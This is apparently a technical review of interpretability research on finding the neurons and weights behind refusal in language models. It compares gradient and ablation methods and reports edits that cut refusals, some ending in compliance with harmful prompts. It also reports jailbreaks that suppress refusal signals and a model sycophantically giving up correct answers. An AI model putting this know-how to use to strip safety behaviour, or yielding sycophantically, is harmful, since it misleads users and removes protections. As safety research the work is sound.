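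Medical and legal prompts required the heaviest edits. With relevance propagation, Eswar and colleagues had to zero 10 per cent of the rows, which raised perplexity to between 40 and 50 and reduced the GSM8K score to zero. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four answer choices per question, fell from 68 per cent to 23, slightly below the 25 expected from guessing. They attribute this collapse to the number of rows zeroed, not the method used to choose them, but their results for integrated gradients suggest that the method matters too. Zeroing only 1 per cent of the rows with that method produced refusal rates of 58 per cent on medical prompts and 54 per cent on legal ones, with a perplexity of 13. However, the model then solved only 18 per cent of the GSM8K problems after the medical edit and 6 per cent after the legal one.

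It is also unclear how much of the increase is genuine refusal. Eswar and colleagues choose the rows using the scores of refusal openings such as "Unfortunately", and the classifier that judges the replies is sensitive to similar wording. A model that had learned only to begin like a refusal could do well on both. They acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely, because the edited model also refused 76 to 98 per cent of the hate and crime questions in SorryBench, a separate benchmark. But the same classifier judged those replies, and the edits that zeroed random rows reached 78 and 84 per cent, so the SorryBench results do little to distinguish the gradient-based edits from random ones.

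The audit also doesn't show whether the unedited model needs any of these rows to refuse. Showing this would require removing rows that support refusal and checking whether existing refusals disappear, a test that Eswar and colleagues deliberately leave out.

### Two methods, two lists

Relevance propagation and integrated gradients both produce refusals, but they mostly select different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1 per cent of rows from each method for the same model and topic, and found an overlap of 3 to 6 per cent in all four models. On Llama 3.1 8B, each list has about 13,800 rows, and 1,100 to 1,500 rows are on both lists. Two random lists of that length would share about 140.

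The choice of method can change which rows are selected much more than the choice of topic does. On Qwen3-8B, relevance propagation's lists for hate and crime have an overlap of 0.45, but the two methods' lists for hate have an overlap of only 0.05. A researcher who used relevance propagation might notice that hate and crime depend on many of the same rows and conclude that these rows are the mechanism, even though the other method would have selected a largely different set.

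Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant: many different sets of rows can produce it. The low overlap shows that neither list is unique. However, the two lists still share over a thousand rows, which might contribute much of the effect of both edits. No experiment in the audit zeroes only those rows.

Neither integrated gradients nor relevance propagation is better in general. In the two small Llama models, integrated gradients produced more refusals for nine of the ten combinations of model and topic. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, each method produced more for five of the ten. Eswar and colleagues suggest that the better method is the one whose high-scoring rows lie where the model computes refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, relevance propagation favours late layers and integrated gradients favours early ones, while on Qwen3-8B both favour early layers. They proposed this explanation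 after seeing the results, so researchers can't yet use it to choose a method for a new model.

### A gradient-free score that accounts for direction

Liu and colleagues provide the comparison that the audit lacks. They score MLP neurons in the strict sense, without gradients, but their score depends on whether a neuron's output points along the refusal margin. It multiplies two numbers:

$$I = c \times (a' - a)$$

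Here $c$ is the dot product of the neuron's output vector and the margin direction, which they calculate from the weights. The neuron's activation is $a$ on a harmful prompt and $a'$ on a copy with the key words misspelt, which makes the harmful content harder for the model to recognise. If $c$ is 0.4 and the misspelling lowers the activation from 2.0 to 0.5, the score is 0.4 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −0.6, meaning that the neuron's direct contribution to the margin has fallen by 0.6 points. They rank neurons by the root mean square of this score over many prompts.

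Both factors matter. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons only by the change in activation, ablating 50 of them was less effective than ablating 10. They explain that the larger set included neurons with opposing effects, which partly cancelled. The result fits the poor performance of mean activation in the refusal test.

The score is also closer to a gradient method than its name suggests. Attribution patching multiplies the same change in activation by the full gradient of the margin, which includes the neuron's effect through later layers. Liu and colleagues use only the neuron's direct effect on the margin, so they need no backward pass.

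They compared their score with the plain gradient, gradient × activation and integrated gradients on six models. The table shows how much the refusal margin changed after they ablated the top neurons, using the best of the three gradient methods in each case. A larger drop is better:

| Model | 10 neurons, best gradient method | 10 neurons, gradient-free | 50 neurons, best gradient method | 50 neurons, gradient-free |
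|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | −2.1% | +4.5% | −31.6% | −29.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | −40.7% | −56.2% | −51.7% | −61.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −31.5% | −26.4% | −63.0% | −56.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −48.5% | −50.7% | −64.1% | −58.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −18.7% | +3.6% | −49.4% | −33.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −25.2% | −10.7% | −43.4% | −30.2% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that their gradient-free score works better on Qwen models and gradients work better on Llama. Their results clearly support the Llama claim, but the Qwen claim overstates the score's advantage. With 50 neurons, the score beat the best of three gradient methods only on Qwen3-4B. Taking the best of three favours gradients, but integrated gradients alone also beat the gradient-free score on four of the six models and roughly tied on a fifth.

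Ablating the top ten neurons in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 56.2 per cent, but Liu and colleagues seem to have measured this drop on the same 16 prompts they used to choose the neurons. On 200 new harmful prompts, the drop was only 1.8 per cent. Ablating the top 50 lowered the margin on the new prompts by 56.6 per cent, so the larger set does generalise. Comparisons between very short lists of neurons can evidently depend on a handful of prompts.

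The comparison also favours the gradient-free score because that score contrasts the original prompt with the misspelt one, while none of the three gradient methods, as Liu and colleagues describe them, uses that pair. They say that gradients find neurons of general importance, a problem usually addressed by contrasting prompts. Attribution patching on the same pairs would have shown whether the full gradient is better or worse than its direct part.

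The practical advantage is easier to establish. Liu and colleagues estimate that backpropagation takes about three times as much memory, and that a model with 72 billion parameters would need two GPUs for their method but at least eleven for integrated gradients. Gradients can also miss important neurons. *Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports a test on Qwen2.5-3B in which the 20 neurons ranked highest by a plain gradient included none of four known to control refusal.

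### What the gradient is a gradient of

A comparison on single weights suggests that the quantity a researcher differentiates can matter more than whether they use a gradient at all. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, disturbed the top 1 per cent of weights under several scores. They then measured the harmful-compliance rate on HarmBench, with GPT-4o as the judge:

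| Score | Gradient? | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | | 15.3% | 16.2% | 3.2% |
| Random | No | 15.6% | 16.9% | 3.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues' selector | No | 28.5% | 31.8% | 10.5% |
| Size of the loss gradient | Yes | 32.4% | 37.5% | 5.8% |
| Wanda | No | 36.8% | 40.0% | 7.5% |
| SNIP | Yes | 37.6% | 42.8% | 9.8% |
| Gradient through a safety judge | Yes | 59.1% | 56.3% | 24.2% |

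SNIP was only slightly better than Wanda, and the gradient alone was worse than Wanda on all three models. The clear winner was the score that Qi and colleagues designed themselves. If $S$ is the average probability that a second model, Llama Guard, gives to a reply being safe, the score of a weight $\theta$ is

$$\left|\,\sigma(\theta)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta}\,\right|$$

where $\sigma(\theta)$ is a standard deviation that estimates how far the weight is likely to move. A reply consists of separate tokens, and there is no gradient through the choice of one token over another. Qi and colleagues therefore replace each chosen token with a smooth mixture of tokens, which lets them trace the judge's verdict back to the weights of the model under test.

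Their score differs from SNIP in its target and its scaling, so using a judge may not explain all of the improvement. But the target addresses a weakness in the audit. The target depends on the content of a complete reply, so a weight that affects only the opening words should score highly only if those words change the judge's verdict.

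## Why can a gradient misjudge a neuron's importance?

Even with a well-chosen target, the gradient at one activation can mispredict the effect of a large change, so neurons that matter can score close to zero and neurons with little to do with refusal can rank at the top. Most of these errors have known fixes, but the fixes require extra computation, and some improve the scores without improving the choice of neurons.

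### Saturation and backup

Suppose that two neurons contribute to the refusal margin as

$$m = 4\min(h_1 + h_2,\; 1)$$

and that both have an activation of 1. Their sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so the margin is 4 and stays at 4 if either activation changes slightly.

| Measure | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin lost after ablation | 0 | 0 | 4 |
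| Integrated gradients | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Integrated gradients gets the total right because its path starts with both neurons at zero. The slope for each neuron is 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half, so it averages 2.

The example combines saturation, where small changes no longer affect the output, with backup, where each neuron is enough on its own. The gradient correctly predicts the effect of ablating one neuron, so ablating neurons one at a time would not reveal the problem. If $h_2$ were 0.5, both gradients would still be 0, but ablating $h_1$ would lower the margin by 2. A researcher could find that error by ablating single neurons, but only if they included neurons with a score of zero.

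Integrated gradients does not reveal the backup either. It gives each neuron a score of 2, just as it would if the margin were $2h_1 + 2h_2$, where ablating either neuron lowers the margin by 2. To find backups, a researcher has to change several neurons together, or silence the neurons already found and search again, as Li and colleagues did with image-and-text models.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) examines saturation in attention. The softmax that produces a head's attention weights is almost flat when a weight is near 0 or 1. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions, and one has a raw score 8 points higher than the other, giving it a weight of 0.9997. Lowering that score by 10 points reduces the weight to 0.12, but the slope at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.003.

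In Pythia-12B, an older open model, this seems to explain many of the components that attribution patching wrongly ranked as unimportant. Most were queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its raw scores. The remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes. However, this corrects only the scores of queries and keys, so an MLP neuron that acts through a saturated head in a later layer still gets the ordinary gradient.

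To handle the neuron's own nonlinearity, Kramár and colleagues score its activation after the nonlinear function instead of before it. This makes the output closer to linear in the quantity they score.

Integrated gradients also has a practical weakness, because a computer measures the slope at only a few points along the path. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang and colleagues examined one connection between components and found almost no slope in the first and last fifths of the path. Widely spaced measurements can misrepresent a short steep part, although the flat stretches cause no error themselves because the output doesn't change there. Their adaptive path made the resulting circuits up to 17.7 per cent more faithful on GPT-2 models. However, the method multiplies the average slope along a bent path by the straight-line change in activation, so the scores no longer have to add up to the total change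 in output. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes a worse case, for input tokens, in which the whole path misses the region where the output changes.

How much saturation matters depends on the task. *Matryoshka attribution* compares attribution methods on whole attention heads and MLPs by measuring how well the components each method selects reproduce the model's behaviour (higher is better). On four subject–verb agreement tasks, input × gradient and integrated gradients both scored between 1.10 and 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, integrated gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20, while input × gradient scored 0.14 on each.

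### Effects that cancel

A neuron's direct effect on the margin can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is +0.1. A 10 per cent error in the indirect effect, making it −0.99, reduces the estimated total to +0.01, a tenth of the correct value.

Kramár and colleagues' remedy, GradDrop, blocks the gradient through each layer in turn, computes all the scores each time, and averages their absolute values. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect disrupts the cancellation in at least one of the estimates. GradDrop and the attention correction together make up their improved method, AtP\*.

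In a test on Pythia-12B, using a prompt that asks for the country of a given city, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the MLP neurons that the plain gradient had underrated most. For two of the three worst cases, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects largely cancelled. The third neuron had no direct effect, so its error must have another cause, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

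GradDrop needs a backward pass for every layer, and it helps less when researchers average over many prompts, because a neuron's effects may cancel on one prompt but not on the next. For MLP neurons scored over many prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching, and they take the absolute value on each prompt before averaging.

Researchers can check for important neurons that were missed, whichever attribution method they used. They set aside the top-ranked neurons, patch random subsets of the rest, and compare the effects of subsets that include a given neuron with the effects of those that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effect of any neuron outside the top-ranked group.

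The check relies on effects roughly adding up, which they don't in the saturated example. If each of the two neurons has an even chance of being in a subset, the comparison gives each an effect of 2, although patching either one alone would do nothing. Kramár and colleagues would count this as bias because they want the effect of patching one neuron alone, but it is useful to someone looking for backup neurons.

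### Later layers that compensate

When one part of a model stops working, later parts often make up for some of the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after one attention layer is ablated, another layer compensates. This happens even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to produce backup units.

Part of the compensation is mechanical, because the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its norm before using it. Removing a component that increased the norm makes this divisor smaller, which amplifies the remaining components. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that this rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of an attention head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest.

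A gradient can overstate a neuron's importance when a later neuron starts to compensate only after the first neuron's activation has dropped substantially. Suppose a neuron adds 3.0 to the margin and a later neuron subtracts 2.0 in proportion to it. Halving the first neuron's activation halves both numbers, so gradient × activation and ablation both give 1.0. Now suppose the later neuron does nothing at first and adds 2.0 only once the first neuron is nearly off. Ablation still gives 1.0, but gradient × activation gives 3.0.

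The newest evidence favours proportional compensation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers changed these neurons' activations by graded amounts and measured how much 81 later units contributed to the verdict. These units included MLP neurons and directions taken from the weight matrices.

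For 68 of the 81, the contribution changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 were what Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights, which oppose the main neurons, and 16 reinforced the main neurons. Lines fitted to three amounts of change also predicted the results at two intermediate amounts reasonably well, explaining 65 to 91 per cent of the variation depending on the model. The counterweights already opposed the main neurons in the unmodified model. When the main signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair.

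If this holds generally, a gradient that includes the effects of later layers should account for most of the compensation. It would then match the ablation result, and both would be smaller than the neuron's direct contribution. But Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units because their output vectors favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so compensating units may be less common elsewhere. They also studied a judgement that the models express in one token, and refusal may behave differently.

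### Which change counts as switching a neuron off?

The ablation used to check a gradient score depends on a baseline too. Ahmad and colleagues put every replacement value on one scale. If a neuron has activation $a$ on a prompt and $a'$ on its matched partner, setting it to $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(\bar a - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes the two prompts, and at −1, it has the value from the partner prompt. The neuron from the earlier baseline example had an activation of 1.2 on the burglary question, 0.2 on the painting question and 1.1 on ordinary text:

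| New value | Dose |
|---|---|
| 1.2 (unchanged) | +1.0 |
| 1.1 (average on ordinary text) | +0.8 |
| 0.7 (midpoint of the pair) | 0 |
| 0.2 (value on the harmless prompt) | −1.0 |
| 0 | −1.4 |

Mean ablation barely affects the difference between the prompts here, while zero ablation overshoots it by an amount that varies from pair to pair. If a neuron's activations on the two prompts were 1.2 and 1.1, and these counted as doses of +1 and −1, setting the neuron to zero would be a dose of −23.

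A gradient score may match mean ablation and disagree with zero ablation on the same neuron, without either being wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes the same problem in common tests of attribution methods. These tests insert or delete the highest-scoring inputs and measure the output, and their results depend strongly on what replaces a deleted input.

For refusal, the most natural baseline is the neuron's value on a matched harmless prompt, because it changes only what differs between the two requests. But this baseline requires well-matched pairs, and it leaves out any contribution the neuron makes equally on both prompts.

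### Neurons with almost no slope

A neuron can also have a large effect without any saturation. Let $t$ be the change in its activation, and suppose that the margin changes by

$$\alpha t + \tfrac{1}{2}\beta t^2$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope at the starting point and $\beta$ is the curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. If $\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 2$ and $t = 3$, the gradient predicts no change, but the margin changes by 9. Integrated gradients, taken over the same change, would give the correct 9.

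Liu calls neurons like this "silent gates" and gives two harmless examples. One MLP neuron in Qwen3-4B makes the model reply in Chinese instead of English when pushed hard enough. It did so on all 12 test prompts, although its gradient was in the bottom few per cent of neurons. Another, in Llama 3.1 8B, makes the model multiply when asked to add. In a pool of 61 neurons, it ranked last by gradient and first by curvature. For each neuron, ten random neurons from the same layer never produced the switch, so the effects are specific to these two neurons.

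A gradient can also miss a neuron's effect if it is computed from the score of the wrong token. With the arithmetic neuron, no product appeared in the first six tokens of the reply, and the switch became visible only at the eighth. A gradient of the first token's score would be unlikely to detect it. The language neuron, by contrast, changed the first token.

Liu attributes these neurons' near-zero gradients to their output vectors, which are nearly at right angles to the direction that determines the behaviour's token scores, so the effect has to come from later layers. This explains why the direct effect is small, but a full gradient includes later layers too, so those layers must also respond very little to a small change in the neuron's activation. The explanation fits the arithmetic neuron poorly, because Liu describes it elsewhere as an exception whose output does lie along that direction.

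Curvature can explain why the gradient missed a neuron that researchers already know about, but it doesn't reliably find new ones. Liu scanned 200 neurons for high curvature, but the leading candidates in Qwen models had no effect when perturbed.

The experiments also define control generously. Liu adds a multiple of the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, and the norm of the addition can be a sizeable fraction of the stream's norm. This tests what a neuron can do when forced, whereas attribution scores estimate what it contributes at normal activations. A near-zero gradient may therefore be accurate for a neuron that the model hardly uses on that prompt.

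Liu tested only the local gradient of the next token and makes no claim about integrated gradients. The usual form of integrated gradients might not help much, because its path ends at the neuron's actual activation. If a neuron is barely active on the prompt, the path never reaches the activation levels at which the neuron would change the behaviour.

### High scores for the wrong neurons

The plain gradient, without the activation factor, grows with the length of a neuron's output vector, and part of that length is arbitrary. Halving a gated neuron's linear input vector and doubling its output vector would leave the model's behavior unchanged but double the gradient with respect to the activation. Gradient × activation would stay the same, because the activation would be half as large. Liu adds that changing the activations of neurons with long output vectors tends to ruin the text, since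 even a modest change overwhelms the rest of the residual stream.

In the Qwen2.5-3B test where the plain gradient missed all four known refusal neurons, Liu also tried a contrast-based filter. The filter starts from the change in each neuron's average activation between matched harmful and harmless prompts, and removes neurons that seem likely to wreck the text:

| Result | Top 20 by gradient | Top 19 by contrast filter |
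|---|---|---|
| Known control neurons found | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Inert neurons | 15 | 0 |
| Neuron–prompt combinations that ended refusal | 18 of 480 | 54 of 456 |

The last row counts fluent replies that did not refuse, whether or not they contained harmful help. The success rate was about 12 per cent with the filter and 4 per cent with the gradient.

The contrast-based filter found all four known neurons, but it had an advantage because Liu usually finds control neurons by contrasting activations. The success rates are better evidence because they don't depend on which neurons were already known. It is also unclear why so many of the neurons selected by gradient were inert, since Liu's account of long output vectors predicts that they would break the text rather than have no effect.

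The other main reason a neuron can falsely appear important is that it has a general role, such as supporting grammar. Matched prompts help screen out such neurons. Attribution patching on matched prompts also helps with this, but it would still score a silent gate near zero because it multiplies the change in activation by the slope.

The contrast also produces false positives. In Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked all six known refusal neurons in the top 50 of 301,056, but the highest-ranked neuron gave no coherent control. Liu examined 18 other high-ranking candidates and rejected them all, because 13 failed the test for coherent control and five changed how the replies sounded but not what help they gave.

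Attribution methods for image classifiers had similar problems years earlier. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites the work of Adebayo and colleagues and of Kindermans and colleagues as the standard analyses. Adebayo's group replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and found that some methods still marked much the same parts of an image as important. Kindermans's group shifted every input by a constant, adjusted the network so that its outputs stayed the same, and found that some methods' scores changed anyway. A researcher could apply the first test to safety neurons by randomising the model's weights, scoring the neurons again, and checking that the original ranking disappears.

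### Correcting the estimates

Two recent papers try to repair attribution patching instead of replacing it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the curvature term that a first-order estimate leaves out. For one neuron whose activation changes by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\delta\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^2\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2}$$

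In the silent-gate example this gives 0 + 9, which is exactly right because that margin has no higher-order terms.

The second derivative has to cover the whole network after the neuron. Zhang and Wang compared it with the curvature of the neuron's own activation function and found that the two differed by a factor of 2 to 66 and had a correlation of 0.04. Correcting with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Most of the error in attribution patching therefore comes from how later layers respond.

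They also use the size of the second term divided by the size of the first as a warning that an estimate may be inaccurate. A ratio near 1 means the correction is about as large as the estimate, and a silent gate has an infinite ratio. In one model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the estimates it flagged were that far off.

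The correction's success varies widely. These are the average errors for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, who receives an object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
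| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Pythia-410M, who receives an object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

The one-step correction more than doubled the error in Pythia-410M because the change in activation was too large for a curve fitted at the starting point. Splitting the change into five parts and correcting each one fixed this. Zhang and Wang summarise the one-step improvement for attention heads as 72 to 90 per cent, but it is 62 per cent or less in thirteen of the fourteen comparisons in their main results.

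The correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7 per cent for MLP neurons scored after the activation function, which is where searches for safety neurons usually score them. Zhang and Wang attribute this small reduction to the nearly linear effect of such activations, which would leave little curvature to correct at the activation changes they tested.

The one-step correction also takes more computation than exact patching. According to the paper, the correction needs two backward passes for each component on each prompt. Exact patching needs only one forward pass and has no approximation error. The finding about where the error comes from therefore seems more valuable than the correction itself.

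Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact patching directly. On one prompt, many neurons' estimates tend to be wrong in the same direction, so measuring a few neurons exactly can improve the estimates for the others. Their method, Guided-AP, works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Divide the neurons into eight groups by the size of the estimate, and patch a small sample from each group exactly.
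3. Find the median error in the sample, and add it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron.
4. Spend the remaining budget on patching the neurons with the largest estimates.

If the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the method adds 0.02 to each unmeasured estimate. The average error would be 0.096, mostly because of the one neuron with an error of 0.40.

In Gemma 2 9B, the shared error was estimated by measuring 256 of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer. Shifting the gradient estimates to correct for it reduced the average error by 17 per cent on identifying who receives an object, 20 per cent on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent on factual recall, compared with using the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the reductions were 14 to 18 per cent. The sample has to represent ordinary neurons. Estimating the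 shared error from the neurons with the largest estimates gave worse results than no shift in eight of nine settings.

They also corrected estimates of attention heads' average effects over many prompts in two Qwen models. Each head got its own correction, learned from earlier prompts of the same task. This reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent on factual recall, but raised it by 52 per cent in one model on the task of identifying who receives an object. They suspect the error rose because the earlier measurements favoured prompts on which a head's estimate was large.

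The percentage gains on single prompts matter less for choosing neurons than they appear to, because adding the same number to every unmeasured neuron's estimate doesn't change the order of those neurons. Guided-AP and the simpler approach of patching the neurons with the largest estimates both found nearly all of the ten most important MLP neurons on the Gemma tasks. Gradients therefore seem to produce a good shortlist when importance means the effect of giving one neuron its value from another prompt. Liu's results concern much larger changes, and a slope measured at normal activations is of little use for predicting the effects of such changes.

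Neither correction solves the backup problem, because both are meant to approximate the effect of patching one component alone, and that effect is exactly zero in the two-neuron example.

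## What exactly do the located neurons control?

Even a perfectly accurate attribution score would measure only how much a neuron changes the refusal margin, which compares opening words. A neuron could change the margin by helping the model recognise harm, by helping it decide to refuse, or by making "Sorry" a more likely first word. A developer who protected neurons that only do the last of these would preserve the model's tendency to open with "Sorry", but perhaps not its ability to recognise harm or decide to refuse.

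### Recognising harm without refusing

In language models, recognising harm and refusing can each happen without the other. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two directions in the residual stream. The first separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the second separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. In Llama 2, the two directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

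Adding either direction to the stream can make a model refuse a harmless request, so refusals alone aren't enough to tell what each direction represents. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not. For a request about making a bomb, the model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". A direction that made requests seem more dangerous should not have this effect, so the refusal direction apparently promotes words of refusal, even when "No" means that the request is harmless.

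In a discussion of their online summary, the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may work in this shallow way, and left open whether models represent the idea of refusing at all. They also found that some jailbreaks remove the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal in place. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both signals before the reply begins, so whether the harmfulness signal survives probably depends on the attack.

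### Fifty neurons and the form of a refusal

Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on what located neurons do. Ablating 50 MLP neurons in Qwen3-4B, 0.014 per cent of the total, cut the refusal margin by more than half. The form of the reply changed on about 80 per cent of 520 harmful prompts, but the researchers counted only three replies as compliance, all about cybersecurity and all with disclaimers.

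| Change after ablation | Replies |
|---|---|
| From a stock refusal to a warning about harm, with no help | 296 (57%) |
| From a stock refusal to an unclear reply | 96 (18%) |
| From an unclear reply to a firmer refusal | 7 (1%) |
| From a stock refusal to compliance with a disclaimer | 3 (0.6%) |

Before the edit, a typical reply said the model was unable to assist, then warned that hacking is illegal and unethical. After the edit, the model left out the first statement and gave the warning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neurons control how the model refuses, not whether it refuses.

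The 296 warnings support this conclusion well, but the 96 unclear replies don't. One unclear reply begins an article titled "The Climate Change Myth", which looks like the start of what the user asked for. If all 96 counted as compliance, the compliance rate would be 19 per cent instead of 0.6 per cent.

The seven firmer refusals show how much the categories depend on phrasing. In these responses to prompts about suicide, the model changed from "I am unable to" to "I cannot", which Liu and colleagues scored as a move from unclear to refusal. When they repeated the search using only prompts about suicide, the new top 50 neurons had a 66 per cent overlap with the general set, but the highest-ranked general neuron was no longer in the top 500. The neurons that affect wording therefore seem to vary with the topic.

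The model still gave the warnings after 500 neurons were ablated. Liu and colleagues attribute the warnings to knowledge from the main training run that reaches the output by other routes. However, they had ranked the neurons by their effect on refusal openings, so a search aimed at the warnings themselves might find other neurons that contribute to them.

### How a first-token measure misreads the result

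The margin alone may not reliably show how much of the model's safety the edit removed, because many of the edited model's replies begin with words like "Hacking" or "Creating", which count as neither refusal nor compliance openings. Taken by itself, the margin would suggest that the edit removed most of the model's safety. Liu and colleagues found that the sign of the margin matched the generated text on 94 to 100 per cent of harmful prompts, but they seem to have tested unedited models. We can't assume the match holds once an edit has introduced a new kind of opening.

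Longer replies don't solve the problem if the scoring is crude. In another test on Qwen3-4B, Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons and generated 60 tokens for each prompt they had used to locate those neurons. They report that 12 of the 14 prompts the model had refused (86 per cent) "flipped" to compliance, compared with 0.6 per cent in the larger test. The prompts were different, but the most likely explanation is that the smaller test counted any reply without a stock refusal as compliance.

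The choice of target words also affects which neurons the search finds. When Liu and colleagues cut the compliance list from five tokens to two, 78 to 86 per cent of the top 50 neurons stayed the same. Expanding the refusal list from one token to three kept 54 per cent, and replacing the refusal token with another kept only 30 per cent. They consider this appropriate because a new token defines a new quantity to explain. But neurons that carried a general decision to refuse should matter whichever word expresses it, so the low overlap is further evidence that many of these neurons help produce particular words.

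Changing the attribution formula would not remove this dependence. The gradient methods Liu and colleagues tested explain the same margin, and Eswar and colleagues also choose rows by their effect on refusal openings.

Wording and decision are not fully separable, though, because a model continues from its own words. Liu and colleagues searched separately for the neurons behind each of the first four tokens of a refusal such as "I can't provide", and found almost no overlap between the sets. Ablating the first-token set in Llama 3.1 8B made it comply with none of 16 prompts, while ablating the set for one later token made it comply with 14. Perhaps the later-token ablation removed the negation, and the model then continued as if it had agreed to help. That would not explain why ablating all four sets together made it comply with only one prompt.

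### Does the same pattern appear in other models?

Li and colleagues tested whether the located units control the decision to refuse or only the wording of refusals in ten image-and-text models. They silenced the units (factors of MLP activations and coordinates of attention outputs), then measured the loss of refusals both by searching for 17 stock phrases and by asking GPT-4o whether the model had refused. The ratio of the loss measured by GPT-4o to the loss measured by phrase search is near 1 if the model stopped refusing, and near 0 if it mostly stopped using the phrases.

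| Model | Phrases lost (points) | Refusals lost, by judge (points) | Ratio | Ratio on a second prompt set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22.5 | 21.0 | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.0 | 16.5 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 17.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.5 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.5 | 2.0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |

The units clearly affect whether Qwen3-VL-2B refuses, but in Qwen3.5-9B they mostly affect the phrasing. In Gemma 4 31B, they seem to control wording on one set of prompts and the decision on the other, so testing on a single prompt set isn't enough to show what the units control, even for one model. Li and colleagues describe eight of the ten models as showing an effect on the decision, but they include ratios as low as 0.37, where most of the lost phrases were not lost refusals.

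Liu and colleagues found that ablation moves the margin much further in some model families than in others. Ablating 50 neurons lowered the margin by 61 per cent in Qwen3-4B and by 39 per cent in both Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 2 9B, ablation had no effect at any number of neurons they tried, and they report the same for Gemma 4.

One way to explain why ablation affects some models more than others is to divide the last MLP's contribution to the margin by the contribution already in the residual stream when it enters the last layer. A high ratio means that the model is still computing much of its refusal signal in the last layer, where removing neurons can affect it. The ratio accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in ablation effects across 13 models, but it can mislead in individual cases. For example, ablation had the same effect in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, although their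 ratios are 0.62 and 0.20.

Liu and colleagues suggest that ablation doesn't affect refusal in Gemma 2 because an extra normalisation step rescales the MLP's output before it joins the residual stream. This is doubtful, because the same rescaling applies to sycophancy neurons, and ablating 200 of those in Gemma 2 9B lowered the sycophancy margin by 58 per cent. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their standard score gives false positives on models with this step, so they may have ablated the wrong neurons. Li and colleagues reduced refusals in Gemma 4 31B by 17.5 points using 123 units, so the search method probably explains at least part of why Liu and colleagues found no effect.

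### Twenty neurons and agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, raises the same question about wording. Liu and colleagues used the score of "No" minus the score of "Yes" to find MLP neurons involved in sycophancy. They then tested Qwen3.5-2B on 30 factual questions that it answered correctly, challenging each answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong alternative. The model gave in on 36.7 per cent of the questions. After they ablated 20 neurons, it never gave in, although with only 30 questions the true rate could be as high as 10 per cent.

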